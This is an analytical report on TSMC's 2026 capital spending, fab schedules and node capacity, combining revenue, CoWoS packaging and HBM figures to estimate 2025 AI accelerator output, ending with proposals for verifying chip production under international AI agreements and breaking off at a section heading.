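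## Reading capital spending guidance as a sign of future capacity

TSMC's capital expenditure, or capex, pays for the factories and tools that will make chips in later years, whereas its revenue comes from chips it has already sold. TSMC forecasts its capex for the year each January, updates the forecast on later earnings calls and reports its actual spending each quarter. A rising forecast suggests that more chips are coming, but an analyst still has to work out how many, what kind and when.

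### The 2026 budget

TSMC began 2026 with a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, up from the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025. In April, it said it expected to spend toward the high end of that range. It raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July, according to LSEG's transcript. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept that range in October. TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and, according to 郑, $13.8 billion in the third.

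| Call | Budget for 2026 (US$ billion) | Spent so far (US$ billion) | Left to spend (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52–56 | 0 | 52–56 |
| April | Near 56 | 11.1 | About 45 |
| July | 60–64 | 26.8 | 33.2–37.2 |
| October | 60–64 | 40.6 | 19.4–23.4 |

To finish within its range, TSMC must therefore spend 41% to 70% more in the fourth quarter than in the third. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the second quarter's, the year's total would be $56.3 billion, barely above the top of January's range. Tool supply could make the target harder to reach. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans, but in October he described equipment supply as tight, according to Zhang (张).

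A shortfall against guidance would be weak evidence that TSMC had cut its plans. The quarterly figures are cash payments, so paying a large bill in January instead of December moves it from one year's capital spending to the next without changing what TSMC builds.

TSMC still gives no number for later years. In October Huang repeated only that capex from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the past three years. That could be true even if spending fell sharply after 2026. If TSMC spent $62 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in each of the next two years, the total would be $142 billion, or 41% higher. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

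### How TSMC divides the money

In both January and July, TSMC divided its 2026 budget into the same three groups.

| Group | Share of budget | If capex is $60 billion | If capex is $64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $42–48 billion | $44.8–51.2 billion |
| Specialty technologies | About 10% | $6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and others | 10–20% | $6–12 billion | $6.4–12.8 billion |

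Specialty technologies, which are used to make products such as image sensors and car chips, have little to do with AI accelerators. Spending on advanced process technologies funds capacity for the logic wafers that accelerators need, but also for wafers that become phone and computer chips.

The packaging group could receive anywhere from $6 billion to $12.8 billion, and the amount for packaging itself is even less certain. If packaging takes between half and nine tenths of the group's spending, as an illustration, TSMC would spend between $3 billion and $11.5 billion on it. The percentages can't show a trend either, because January's budget implied $5.2 billion to $11.2 billion for the group. The group's spending could therefore have almost halved or more than doubled between the two forecasts while the percentages stayed the same.

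On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested that TSMC report packaging separately. Wei answered that the company moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear. For example, some customers' products needed more testing, which made testers scarce, so TSMC had to buy more. He conceded that 10% to 20% was "a big range". His answer explains why TSMC can't forecast packaging spending precisely, but not why it couldn't publish the amount after the year ends.

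### From spending to output

Wei said in April that a new fab, or chip factory, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full production. In January he had said that the 2026 budget would add "almost none" to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, and was really meant for 2028 and 2029. The record capital spending of 2026 is therefore almost no help in estimating how many accelerators TSMC made that year.

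Factory schedules give a better idea of when capacity will arrive. The table lists TSMC's new 3 nm fabs, with dates from the October call.

| Fab | Progress | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule in October 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete by January 2026, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
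| Japan, second fab | Construction under way by January 2026 | 2028 |

The Arizona building was complete at least 18 months before the date TSMC expects volume production to start. TSMC paid for much of the building before 2026 and is paying for tools in 2026 and 2027, so one factory's cost is spread over several years of capex.

Announcements can come late in this process. TSMC announced the first of the Tainan fabs in April 2026, just over a year before production was due, so it must already have done much of the work. Counting two to three years from the announcement would have put output in 2028 or 2029, well after the scheduled date.

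Neither the schedules nor TSMC's totals include each fab's capacity. 郑 reports that in October TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction and planned five or six abroad in addition to the 13 in Taiwan.

### Growth rates for node capacity

TSMC forecasts how fast its wafer capacity will grow but doesn't state future capacity itself. At the symposium rates Yu quoted, 2 nm capacity would grow 2.9-fold between 2026 and 2028, and combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity would triple between 2022 and 2027. In October, Wei forecast faster growth for the 2 nm family, with annual capacity more than doubling in 2027.

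Wafer counts estimated from node revenue suggest faster growth at 3 nm and 5 nm than the 25% a year in the symposium chart. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 3.45 million wafers at these nodes in 2025. Applying the same prices and a wafer share of 86% to the first nine months of 2026 gives about 3.5 million wafers, equivalent to 4.7 million over a full year. That would be growth of 35%.

Prices about 8% higher than in 2025 would explain the whole difference. But TSMC may also have added capacity faster than the chart showed or run its fabs closer to full. The 25% is also a five-year average, so growth in 2026 alone could be higher. The comparison is therefore only weak additional evidence that using 2025 prices overstates the number of wafers sold in 2026.

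### Why capex doesn't buy a fixed number of wafers

For several reasons, TSMC's capex budget does not convert into capacity at a fixed rate, such as 1,000 more wafers a month for every $200 million.

When Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked in July why TSMC had raised its capital budget, Wei gave growing demand as the main reason and inflation in tool prices as the second. The midpoint of the budget had risen 15% since January, from $54 billion to $62 billion. If prices had risen 5% over the same period, a figure chosen only for illustration, the larger budget would buy only about 9% more. On the same call, Wei had told another analyst that the drivers of higher capex were "all AI related, everything", which by itself would have suggested that the whole increase was for new capacity.

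Newer nodes also cost more per unit of capacity. Huang said in January that each 1,000 wafers a month of capacity required substantially more capex at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and would require even more at A14, which TSMC plans to produce from 2028, but he didn't give amounts. TSMC was already preparing A14 capacity in October 2026, so some of its current spending won't add to chip output for at least a year.

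How much capacity capex adds also depends on where and when TSMC spends it. In January Huang said overseas expansion was one cause of higher capex. A dollar spent in Arizona may therefore add less capacity than one spent in Tainan. In years when TSMC puts up many buildings, a smaller share of the budget goes to the tools that process wafers.

The effect of node and timing can be large. Suppose the tools for 1,000 wafers a month cost $200 million at 3 nm and $300 million at 2 nm, both invented figures. If TSMC spent $30 billion on these tools, it could add capacity for 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm or 100,000 at 2 nm.

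| How TSMC spends $30 billion | 3 nm capacity added (wafers a month) | 2 nm capacity added (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| All on tools | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| One third on buildings, the rest on tools | 100,000 | 67,000 |

The same spending adds more than twice as much wafer capacity in one case as in another. The difference in computing power would be smaller, because a 2 nm wafer usually holds more transistors than a 3 nm one.

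### More wafers from existing fabs

Output can also rise without a matching rise in capex. Revenue from 3 nm grew by about two thirds between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from $8.0 billion to $13.3 billion, although none of the new 3 nm fabs will start volume production before 2027. Some of this growth may have come from higher prices or selling inventory, but the rest must have come from existing fabs.

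TSMC has described three ways of getting more output from its existing fabs. It converts 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, which costs less than building a fab but reduces 5 nm capacity. It shares capacity between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines, so that tools at one node can support production at another. It also raises productivity, the number of wafers it gets from the same equipment. Wei said in January that TSMC would rely on productivity for extra output in 2026 and 2027, while the new fabs were under construction.

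Conversion can't account for all of the growth, because 5 nm revenue rose from $10.1 billion to about $11.3 billion over the same period. Conversion may still explain part of the growth if 7 nm tools or better productivity made up for the converted tools. TSMC doesn't publish how many tools it has converted.

A small productivity gain can add many chips without a new building, and it might not show up in capex at all. Wei said that using AI in TSMC's own fabs had improved productivity by 1% or 2%, which he described as free. Two percent of the 1.3 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers estimated for the third quarter of 2026 is 26,000 wafers. At about 21 two-die accelerators per wafer, as in the earlier example, that would be enough for roughly 550,000 accelerators in a quarter, if TSMC used all those wafers for accelerators and could package them.

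Sharing tools between nodes also makes "3 nm capacity" less definite. If a 7 nm tool spends half its time on 3 nm wafers, the capacity of each node depends on how TSMC schedules the tool. Two honest declarations of 3 nm capacity could differ just because they assume different schedules.

TSMC is also winding down two of its oldest fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and plans to use the space to support leading-edge production. That adds room without a new site or building.

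Some future capacity may not appear in TSMC's capex because another company pays for it. 张 reports that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX started. Wei said several arrangements were possible, as long as TSMC operated the factory. If the partners paid for the building and tools, TSMC could make more wafers without raising its own capex.

### What the 2021 plan predicted

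In 2021 TSMC announced a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, and analysts still refer to it when they ask for a new long-term forecast. On the January 2026 call, Huang said capex was $167 billion over the past five years, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. TSMC therefore spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, only 4% less than planned.

The plan was therefore a good forecast of spending, but the figures below suggest it was a much poorer guide to output. The wafer counts are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

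| Year | Capex (US$ billion) | 3 nm and 5 nm wafers sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022, average | 33 | – |
| 2023 | About 30 | – |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 2.25 million |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 3.45 million |

Capex fell slightly after 2022 and stayed flat until 2025. Steady spending still adds capacity every year, but these totals gave no sign of a 53% jump in advanced wafers in 2025. New factories can't have been the only cause, since Huang named higher capacity utilization as a main reason for the year's better margins. TSMC had built capacity that customers didn't fully use until AI demand grew.

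Readers of the plan in 2021 also could not have known how much of the new capacity would go to AI. Even in 2023, TSMC estimated that server AI processors made up only about 6% of its revenue. Some of the fabs and tools it bought under the plan presumably made accelerators later.

Capex also partly follows TSMC's current revenue. It was about 33% of revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and the 2026 budget is 34% to 36% of the revenue TSMC expects. Huang said in April that he didn't expect a sudden surge in this ratio. The record budget is therefore less surprising than its dollar amount suggests, because TSMC also expects record revenue.

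### Board approvals

TSMC's board approves capital spending at its quarterly meetings, and the company publishes each decision. In 2026 the board approved $44.96 billion in February, $31.28 billion in May, $29.44 billion in August and $40.93 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) gives the total for the four meetings, which is more than twice the year's budget.

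The approvals are larger because they authorize spending that may take place over several years. In August 2024, the board approved $29.62 billion at one meeting (Taipei Times, 2024), almost as much as TSMC spent all year. Adding up a year's approvals therefore doesn't give the year's capex.

The approvals are more useful as an early sign of later spending. Even if all of TSMC's 2026 capex came from that year's approvals, $83 billion to $87 billion would remain unspent, which is within the range of forecasts for 2027. Some of the 2026 spending must have come from older approvals, so the true remainder is probably larger, but TSMC doesn't publish a schedule for using it. The November approval was 2.7 times the $14.98 billion that TSMC announced in November 2025.

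The approvals partly break down the spending by purpose. EconoTimes reports that $19.44 billion of the November amount, or about 48%, was for advanced-process tools. 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026) lists the other purposes as packaging, mature and specialty capacity, buildings, and the 2027 budgets for research equipment, routine capital spending and leases. Some of those items add no production capacity.

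TSMC's spending approvals group packaging with mature and specialty processes, while its annual budget groups it with testing and masks. Comparing the two can't isolate packaging because they don't cover the same spending over the same period.

### The Arizona accounts

TSMC publishes some separate figures for its Arizona subsidiary, which allow a rough estimate of wafer output at a single site. The subsidiary's 2025 revenue was NT$66.8 billion, or about $2.1 billion at the year's average exchange rate of NT$31.11 to the dollar, as given in TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Its first fab, which entered volume production in late 2024, makes 4 nm chips. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 per 4 nm wafer, the revenue would correspond to about 116,000 wafers in the year, or nearly 10,000 a month.

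This avoids having to separate one node from many others, but the price is even less certain than for TSMC as a whole. American wafers may cost customers more, which would lower the estimated wafer count. The subsidiary may also sell wafers to its parent at an internal price that outsiders don't know. When the second fab opens in 2027, the site's revenue will combine 4 nm and 3 nm wafers, so dividing it by a single wafer price will no longer work.

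The figures for future investment in Arizona are much larger and harder to use. In May 2026 the board approved injecting up to $20 billion into the Arizona subsidiary. That moves cash within the group, so adding it to the capital approvals could count the same factory twice. In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, more than four times the company's entire 2026 budget. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule to share, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' needs.

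## Combining the figures into an estimate of AI chip output

The best year for combining TSMC's figures is 2025, because TSMC has published all its results for that year and Epoch AI has estimated how many components AI accelerators used during it. As of 26 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* ended at the fourth quarter of 2025.

There are three ways to estimate AI chip output. Counting every 3 nm and 5 nm wafer gives a ceiling. The share of revenue that TSMC attributes to AI accelerators and its CoWoS packaging capacity each give a narrower figure. To make the results comparable, all three appear below in Blackwell equivalents, the number of Nvidia B200 accelerators that TSMC could have made with the same wafers or for the same money.

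### How many Blackwells a wafer makes

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a Blackwell package taken from a server. It contains two GPU dies, each almost as large as a reticle allows, and eight stacks of HBM, joined by CoWoS-L. Epoch AI puts each die at about 800 square millimeters. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

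Dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and S is the area of a die. The subtracted term accounts for the incomplete dies around the edge. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, d is 294 mm and the formula gives 85 − 23, or about 62 dies.

Many of those dies fail. In its study of the B200's production cost, Epoch AI assumes a die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. With 60% and the midpoint of 80%, the calculation is:

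62 dies × 0.60 ÷ 2 dies per accelerator × 0.80 ≈ 15 Blackwells per logic wafer

The lowest yields give 8 and the highest give 21. The die count seems sound. At the study's wafer price of $17,000, two working dies cost about $910, or 14% of the B200's $6,400 production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* similarly puts the logic at less than 15% of the cost.

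The same article gives a packaging cost of $1,100 per B200. Dividing a CoWoS-L wafer price of $17,000 by that cost gives about 15 working packages per wafer. This is rough, because the $1,100 comes from dividing TSMC's packaging revenue among Nvidia's chips, while the $17,000 is a separate assumption. A wafer has room for 14 square packages of 3.5 reticles each, slightly larger than Blackwell's silicon and memory need, before subtracting any that fail. A range of 12 to 16 working packages per wafer is reasonable.

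A failed package destroys the dies inside it, so at 80% packaging yield each finished Blackwell uses about $1,140 of logic. Adding $1,100 of packaging brings TSMC's revenue per Blackwell to roughly $2,240.

### Three estimates for 2025

Epoch AI's median prices imply that TSMC sold about 3.45 million wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm families in 2025. If TSMC had used all of them for Blackwells, it would have made about 51 million. It could not realistically have reached this ceiling, because it had nowhere near enough packaging capacity and most of the wafers were needed for phones and computers.

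TSMC said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of its revenue, which comes to $20.7 billion to $23.2 billion. At $2,240 each, that would pay for 9.2 million to 10.3 million Blackwells.

The outside estimates of CoWoS packaging capacity imply about 640,000 wafers over the year. At 15 packages per wafer, that is enough for 9.6 million Blackwells.

| Starting point | Inputs from TSMC | Inputs from outside | Blackwell equivalents |
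|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | Revenue by node | Wafer prices, die size, yields | 51 million (25–80 million) |
| AI accelerator revenue | Total revenue, "high-teens percent" | Wafer price, yields, packaging cost | 9.8 million (6.5–12 million) |
| CoWoS capacity | None | Capacity, packages per wafer | 9.6 million (7–11 million) |

The ranges in brackets combine the extreme values of the main inputs. The estimates from revenue and packaging are surprisingly close, partly by luck. Both treat every accelerator as a Blackwell, although many were smaller and used cheaper packaging, and TSMC's revenue figure covers some products that aren't accelerators.

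The memory market provides a check that doesn't depend on TSMC's figures. Micron put the whole HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The memory in a B200 costs about $2,900, so that would have bought enough for about 12 million B200s, or about 8 million of the newer B300s, which carry 50% more memory. An estimate of 20 million Blackwell equivalents would therefore be too high, because there wasn't enough memory for that many chips.

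### Over 90% of packaging, 12% of logic

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Venkat Somala's 12 March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is why the wafer ceiling is so far above the other estimates.

Epoch AI starts from the designers' chip sales, which it mostly infers by dividing revenue by average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips that went into inventory. It then uses each chip's die size, memory and yields to calculate how many wafers and how much memory the chips needed, and divides the results by estimates of world supply.

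Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different random values for the inputs. Each value comes from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero on either side. The published share is the median of the results, with a range that contains 90% of them.

The simulation only accounts for errors within its input ranges. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so an error in dividing it between chip models affects the estimates for logic, packaging and memory. Nvidia's and AMD's accounts don't separate accelerator inventory from other stock. The analysis includes no inventory for Google or Amazon, so it probably underestimates their use. The simulation also draws each input independently, so if yields for several chips were all lower than expected for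 the same reason, the true uncertainty would be wider than the published range.

Epoch AI's packaging estimates are close to those of other analysts. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JPMorgan estimated 52,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and Global Semi Research about 80,000. JPMorgan's estimate of 96,000 for Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, is higher but may include chips for other customers. The agreement is encouraging, though these analysts may rely on some of the same industry reports.

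Epoch AI's newer dataset gives slightly lower shares for 2025: about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. The logic share is lower almost entirely because the estimate of total supply is higher, at 3.83 million wafers instead of 3.2 million to 3.5 million. The four designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers in both versions (12% of the earlier total is 384,000 to 420,000, and 10% of the newer total is 383,000).

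The wafer ceiling is therefore eight to ten times higher than the designers' actual use, and nearly useless for detecting changes in AI output. TSMC's total is 3.16 million wafers at Epoch AI's high wafer prices and 3.88 million at its low ones. The difference of about 720,000 is almost twice the number that went into accelerators, so the four designers could have doubled their use of logic wafers without pushing the total outside that range.

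They had much less room to expand in packaging and memory. If accelerators already took 87% of CoWoS capacity, using all of it would have allowed only 15% more of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the fourth, while their share of HBM rose to 97%. Memory had apparently become the tighter limit by the end of the year.

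The 12% share doesn't mean the other 88% of wafers were available for AI. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. To make more accelerators, TSMC would have had to take wafers from other customers, run its factories harder or build new ones. 郑 reports that logic had also become scarce by October 2026.

### Allowing for manufacturing delays

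Epoch AI's March analysis assumes that TSMC makes an accelerator's logic wafers about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships. Epoch AI's newer dataset assumes 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, while its *FAQ* gives 12. All three assume 8 weeks for packaging.

Part of the disagreement may come from different starting points. The 10-week figure counts from when the wafer is finished, because TSMC records revenue when it ships finished wafers. Counting from the start of production would give a longer delay. The delay also varies between chips, and a designer can hold dies for weeks before sending them to packaging.

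With a 16-week delay, the accelerators sold in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI therefore compares them with one third of 2024's wafer supply plus two thirds of 2025's. With a 10-week delay, about 77% of the wafers for a quarter's sales were made in the previous quarter and the rest in the same quarter. Because TSMC sold 53% more advanced wafers in 2025 than in 2024, assuming a longer delay reduces the wafer supply used in the comparison, so the same number of accelerators takes a larger share of it.

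Delays matter even more for estimates based on chip sales. Under the 8-week assumption, about two thirds of the accelerators sold in the first quarter of 2025 had entered packaging in 2024. Chip designers record these sales in 2025, but a count of CoWoS wafers would include the chips in the 2024 total.

### From chip sales to chips produced

Comparing the designers' sales with TSMC's output first requires a count of accelerators sold. Epoch AI's January 2026 table of quarterly sales covers Nvidia, Google and AMD through September 2025 but only part of the fourth quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives fourth-quarter totals in H100 equivalents, which measure each chip's calculation speed relative to Nvidia's older H100. Converting these totals to chips requires a guess about which models each company sold, so the count is least reliable for that quarter.

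On this basis, Nvidia sold about 4.4 million accelerators in 2025, Google received 2.6 million and AMD sold 0.4 million. Epoch AI's later estimate puts Amazon's total at about 1.1 million, which brings the combined total to about 8.5 million.

Nvidia's own figures provide a check on part of this count. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwells and 4 million of the previous Hopper generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million and 4.3 million. The model's estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure for Blackwell and slightly above it for Hopper, although his figures were round numbers.

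The estimate for Amazon's chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of new information from Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom for most individual chips. Errors for different chips may partly cancel in the total.

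Sales also omit chips that TSMC has made but the designers haven't sold. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Accountants value inventory at production cost, so dividing by the cost of making an accelerator gives an approximate number of chips.

For finished goods, Epoch AI first subtracts $2.45 billion for older H200 accelerators. About three quarters of the remaining $6.35 billion was probably for AI accelerators, judging by their share of Nvidia's revenue. A mix of B200s and the more expensive B300s would cost about $7,500 each, which gives roughly 0.6 million finished Blackwells.

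The estimate needs another step for unfinished products, because some had used logic wafers but had not yet reached packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 70% had reached it. Bare pairs of dies cost far less than nearly complete accelerators, so the average cost was about $5,500 per unit. Nvidia's stock of unfinished accelerators would then be about 1.2 million units, including 0.8 million that had entered packaging.

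TSMC also supplied dies and packaging for chips that export controls kept Nvidia from selling. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20 accelerators made for China, and it cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

The table adjusts the number of accelerators sold to estimate how many entered packaging in 2025.

| Step | Accelerators (millions) |
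|---|---|
| Sold by the four designers in 2025 | 8.5 |
| Sold in early 2025 but packaged in 2024 | −1.4 |
| Packaged in 2025 for sale by Google, Amazon and AMD in early 2026 | +0.6 |
| Finished Blackwells in Nvidia's inventory | +0.6 |
| Nvidia accelerators in packaging or testing | +0.8 |
| Unsold H200s | +0.7 |
| Written-off H20s packaged in 2025 | +0.3 |
| **Entered packaging in 2025** | **10.1** |

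Production was therefore almost a fifth higher than sales. The estimate includes a few weeks of January 2026, because Nvidia's financial year ends late that month. It leaves out AMD's unsold accelerators. AMD held $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, but Epoch AI can say only that between 15% and 70% of AMD's inventory was for accelerators.

The four designers used about 558,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 for 10.1 million accelerators, or about 18 per wafer. That is more than Blackwell's 15 because TPUs and Trainium chips have smaller packages. Epoch AI calculated the wafer total from the same chip counts, so this ratio doesn't independently confirm them. The wafer total does show that the designers' sales can fit within the packaging capacity that outside analysts reported.

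### Does TSMC's AI revenue fit these counts?

TSMC's AI revenue can also be compared directly with what the designers seem to have paid it. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' accelerators used $7.0 billion of logic and $8.3 billion of CoWoS in 2025. The total of $15.3 billion is 12.5% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC's own figure of "high-teens percent" implies $5.4 billion to $7.9 billion more.

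The gap was similar a year earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates $3.1 billion of logic and $4.0 billion of CoWoS for that year, a total of $7.1 billion. TSMC's "close to mid-teens" figure implies $12.6 billion to $13.5 billion, which is $5.5 billion to $6.4 billion more.

There are several possible explanations for the 2025 gap. The table gives a generous estimate of how much each could contribute.

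| Explanation | Assumption | Effect (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators missing from the count | They used all of the remaining 13% of CoWoS capacity | +2.3 |
| Higher wafer prices | $20,000 instead of $17,500 | +1.0 |
| Lower die yields | 60% instead of 70% on average | +1.2 |
| Higher packaging prices | CoWoS made up 85% of TSMC's packaging revenue | +1.2 |
| Longer delay for logic | 16 weeks instead of 10 | +0.5 |
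| Later recording of packaging revenue | When packaging ends, not when it starts | −0.7 |
| HBM controllers | 5% of the HBM market, for illustration | +1.8 |

Missing accelerators could come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, or be Blackwells not counted in its sales model. Both would need CoWoS packaging, so together they can't exceed what the remaining CoWoS capacity could package. Some of that capacity may also have been idle.

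Timing has a small net effect because two differences work in opposite directions. Accelerator output was growing, so a longer delay between wafer and sale means that TSMC sold more logic in 2025 for chips that reached customers in 2026. But Epoch AI counts packaging when a chip enters the line, and TSMC presumably records the revenue later, so some packaging that Epoch AI counts in late 2025 would appear in TSMC's 2026 revenue.

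Without HBM controllers, the effects in the table add up to $5.5 billion, barely enough to cover the smallest estimate of the gap. Prices, yields and chip counts are unlikely to have all been wrong in the same direction by that much, so TSMC's AI figure probably includes some revenue that Epoch AI's components don't cover. HBM controllers are the clearest case, because TSMC names them in its definition. To explain the whole gap, though, they would have had to account for 15% to 23% of all spending on HBM, which seems too high. Masks, testing and other packaging services could make up some of the rest.

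The comparison with 2024 supports the same conclusion. If the gap arose only because Epoch AI assumed prices that were too low, it should have roughly doubled when spending on components doubled, but it hardly changed in dollars. Revenue growing more slowly than accelerator output would fit that pattern better. However, the comparison covers only two years, and the 2024 estimate may have its own errors, for example from wafers lost to Blackwell's early packaging problems.

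The gap also makes the 12% estimate of accelerators' share of logic less certain. If TSMC's AI revenue came entirely from logic wafers and CoWoS, with CoWoS worth about $9.5 billion at Epoch AI's prices, the logic would be worth $11.2 billion to $13.7 billion, or 18% to 22% of TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm. That range is an upper limit because the AI figure includes other products. Even at that limit, the wafer ceiling would be about five times AI output.

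### The combined estimate

TSMC probably packaged between 10 million and 11 million AI accelerators in 2025, including those for smaller designers. A range of 8 million to 12.5 million covers most plausible errors. In Blackwell equivalents, the central estimate is about 9 million, with a range of 7 million to 11 million.

The top of the range, 12.4 million accelerators, comes from the highest estimates of packaging capacity, which allow about 690,000 CoWoS wafers, at 18 accelerators per wafer. The bottom allows for chip counts that are about 20% too high. That error is larger than those Nvidia's disclosures revealed for either of its chip generations, but smaller than the correction to Amazon's count.

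Packaging capacity rules out some of the totals that TSMC's AI revenue alone would allow. If missing accelerators explained the whole gap, the four designers' total of 10.1 million would have to rise by 35% to 52%, to between 13.7 million and 15.3 million. Those chips would have needed about 750,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers, more than any capacity estimate Epoch AI collected.

The same comparison gives a rough estimate for the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, TSMC's AI revenue was $32,000 to $36,000 per wafer of CoWoS capacity. If capacity is growing steadily toward 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, TSMC could have packaged about 266,000 wafers in the third quarter. At 2025's ratio, its AI revenue that quarter would have been $8.6 billion to $9.6 billion, near the bottom of the $9 billion to $20 billion range consistent with its HPC revenue.

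Revenue per CoWoS wafer has probably risen, because Nvidia's Rubin uses more expensive 3 nm wafers. Other companies also package some accelerators that use TSMC's dies. AI revenue of $13.5 billion, the middle estimate from the HPC figures, would require about $51,000 per CoWoS wafer, roughly 50% more than in 2025. That is possible, but AI revenue of $20 billion would require $75,000 per wafer, which is hard to explain unless TSMC has much more packaging capacity than analysts think.

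The final table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The first three groups are in Blackwell equivalents, and the last is in actual accelerators from the four designers.

| Estimate and input | Source of input | Range of input | Result (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wafer ceiling: 51 million** | | | |
| Wafer price | Outside | 3 nm: $17,000–22,000; 5 nm: $16,000–19,000 | 47–58 |
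| Die yield | Outside | 40–70% | 34–60 |
| Packaging yield | Outside | 65–95% | 42–61 |
| **AI revenue: 9.8 million** | | | |
| Meaning of "high-teens" | TSMC | 17–19% | 9.2–10.3 |
| Die yield | Outside | 40–70% | 7.8–10.6 |
| Revenue from other products | Outside | $0–5 billion | 7.6–9.8 |
| **CoWoS capacity: 9.6 million** | | | |
| Wafers in 2025 | Outside | 600,000–690,000 | 9.0–10.4 |
| Working packages per wafer | Outside | 12–16 | 7.7–10.2 |
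| Share used for accelerators | Outside | 87–100% | 8.4–9.6 |
| **Adjusted chip sales: 10.1 million** | | | |
| Accelerators sold | Outside | 20% below or above 8.5 million | 8.4–11.8 |
| Accelerators' share of Nvidia's inventory | Outside | 70–80% | 10.0–10.2 |
| Delays and inventory | Outside | Left out or included | 8.5–10.1 |

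## Testing a declaration of output against the figures

No treaty or law in force requires TSMC or Taiwan to declare how many AI wafers and accelerators TSMC makes, but researchers have proposed agreements that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Monitoring would start with fabrication and continue through sale, transfer and installation. A plant that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap total annual production, so that nobody built up enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, because a chip's function is hard to tell from its appearance.

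*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists more specific measures. Companies would document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Inspectors would use cameras and employee interviews to help check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and isn't making chips without authorization. They would also audit inventories.

The closest existing requirement is in a US export rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, required chipmakers to report some advanced chip sales every quarter, including the designer, product and quantity sold. However, the requirement covers only "authorized" designers, which are companies in Taiwan and many US-aligned countries that BIS has not yet vetted. It excludes the 33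 designers that BIS approved from the start, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the reports leave out most AI accelerators. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the unvetted designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which they too can drop out of the reports.

The reporting quarters also end a month later than TSMC's, in January, April, July and October. An official could match the reporting period by adding up TSMC's monthly revenue for August to October 2026 (NT$1,613.6 billion), but could not do the same with the node percentages.

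### An invented declaration

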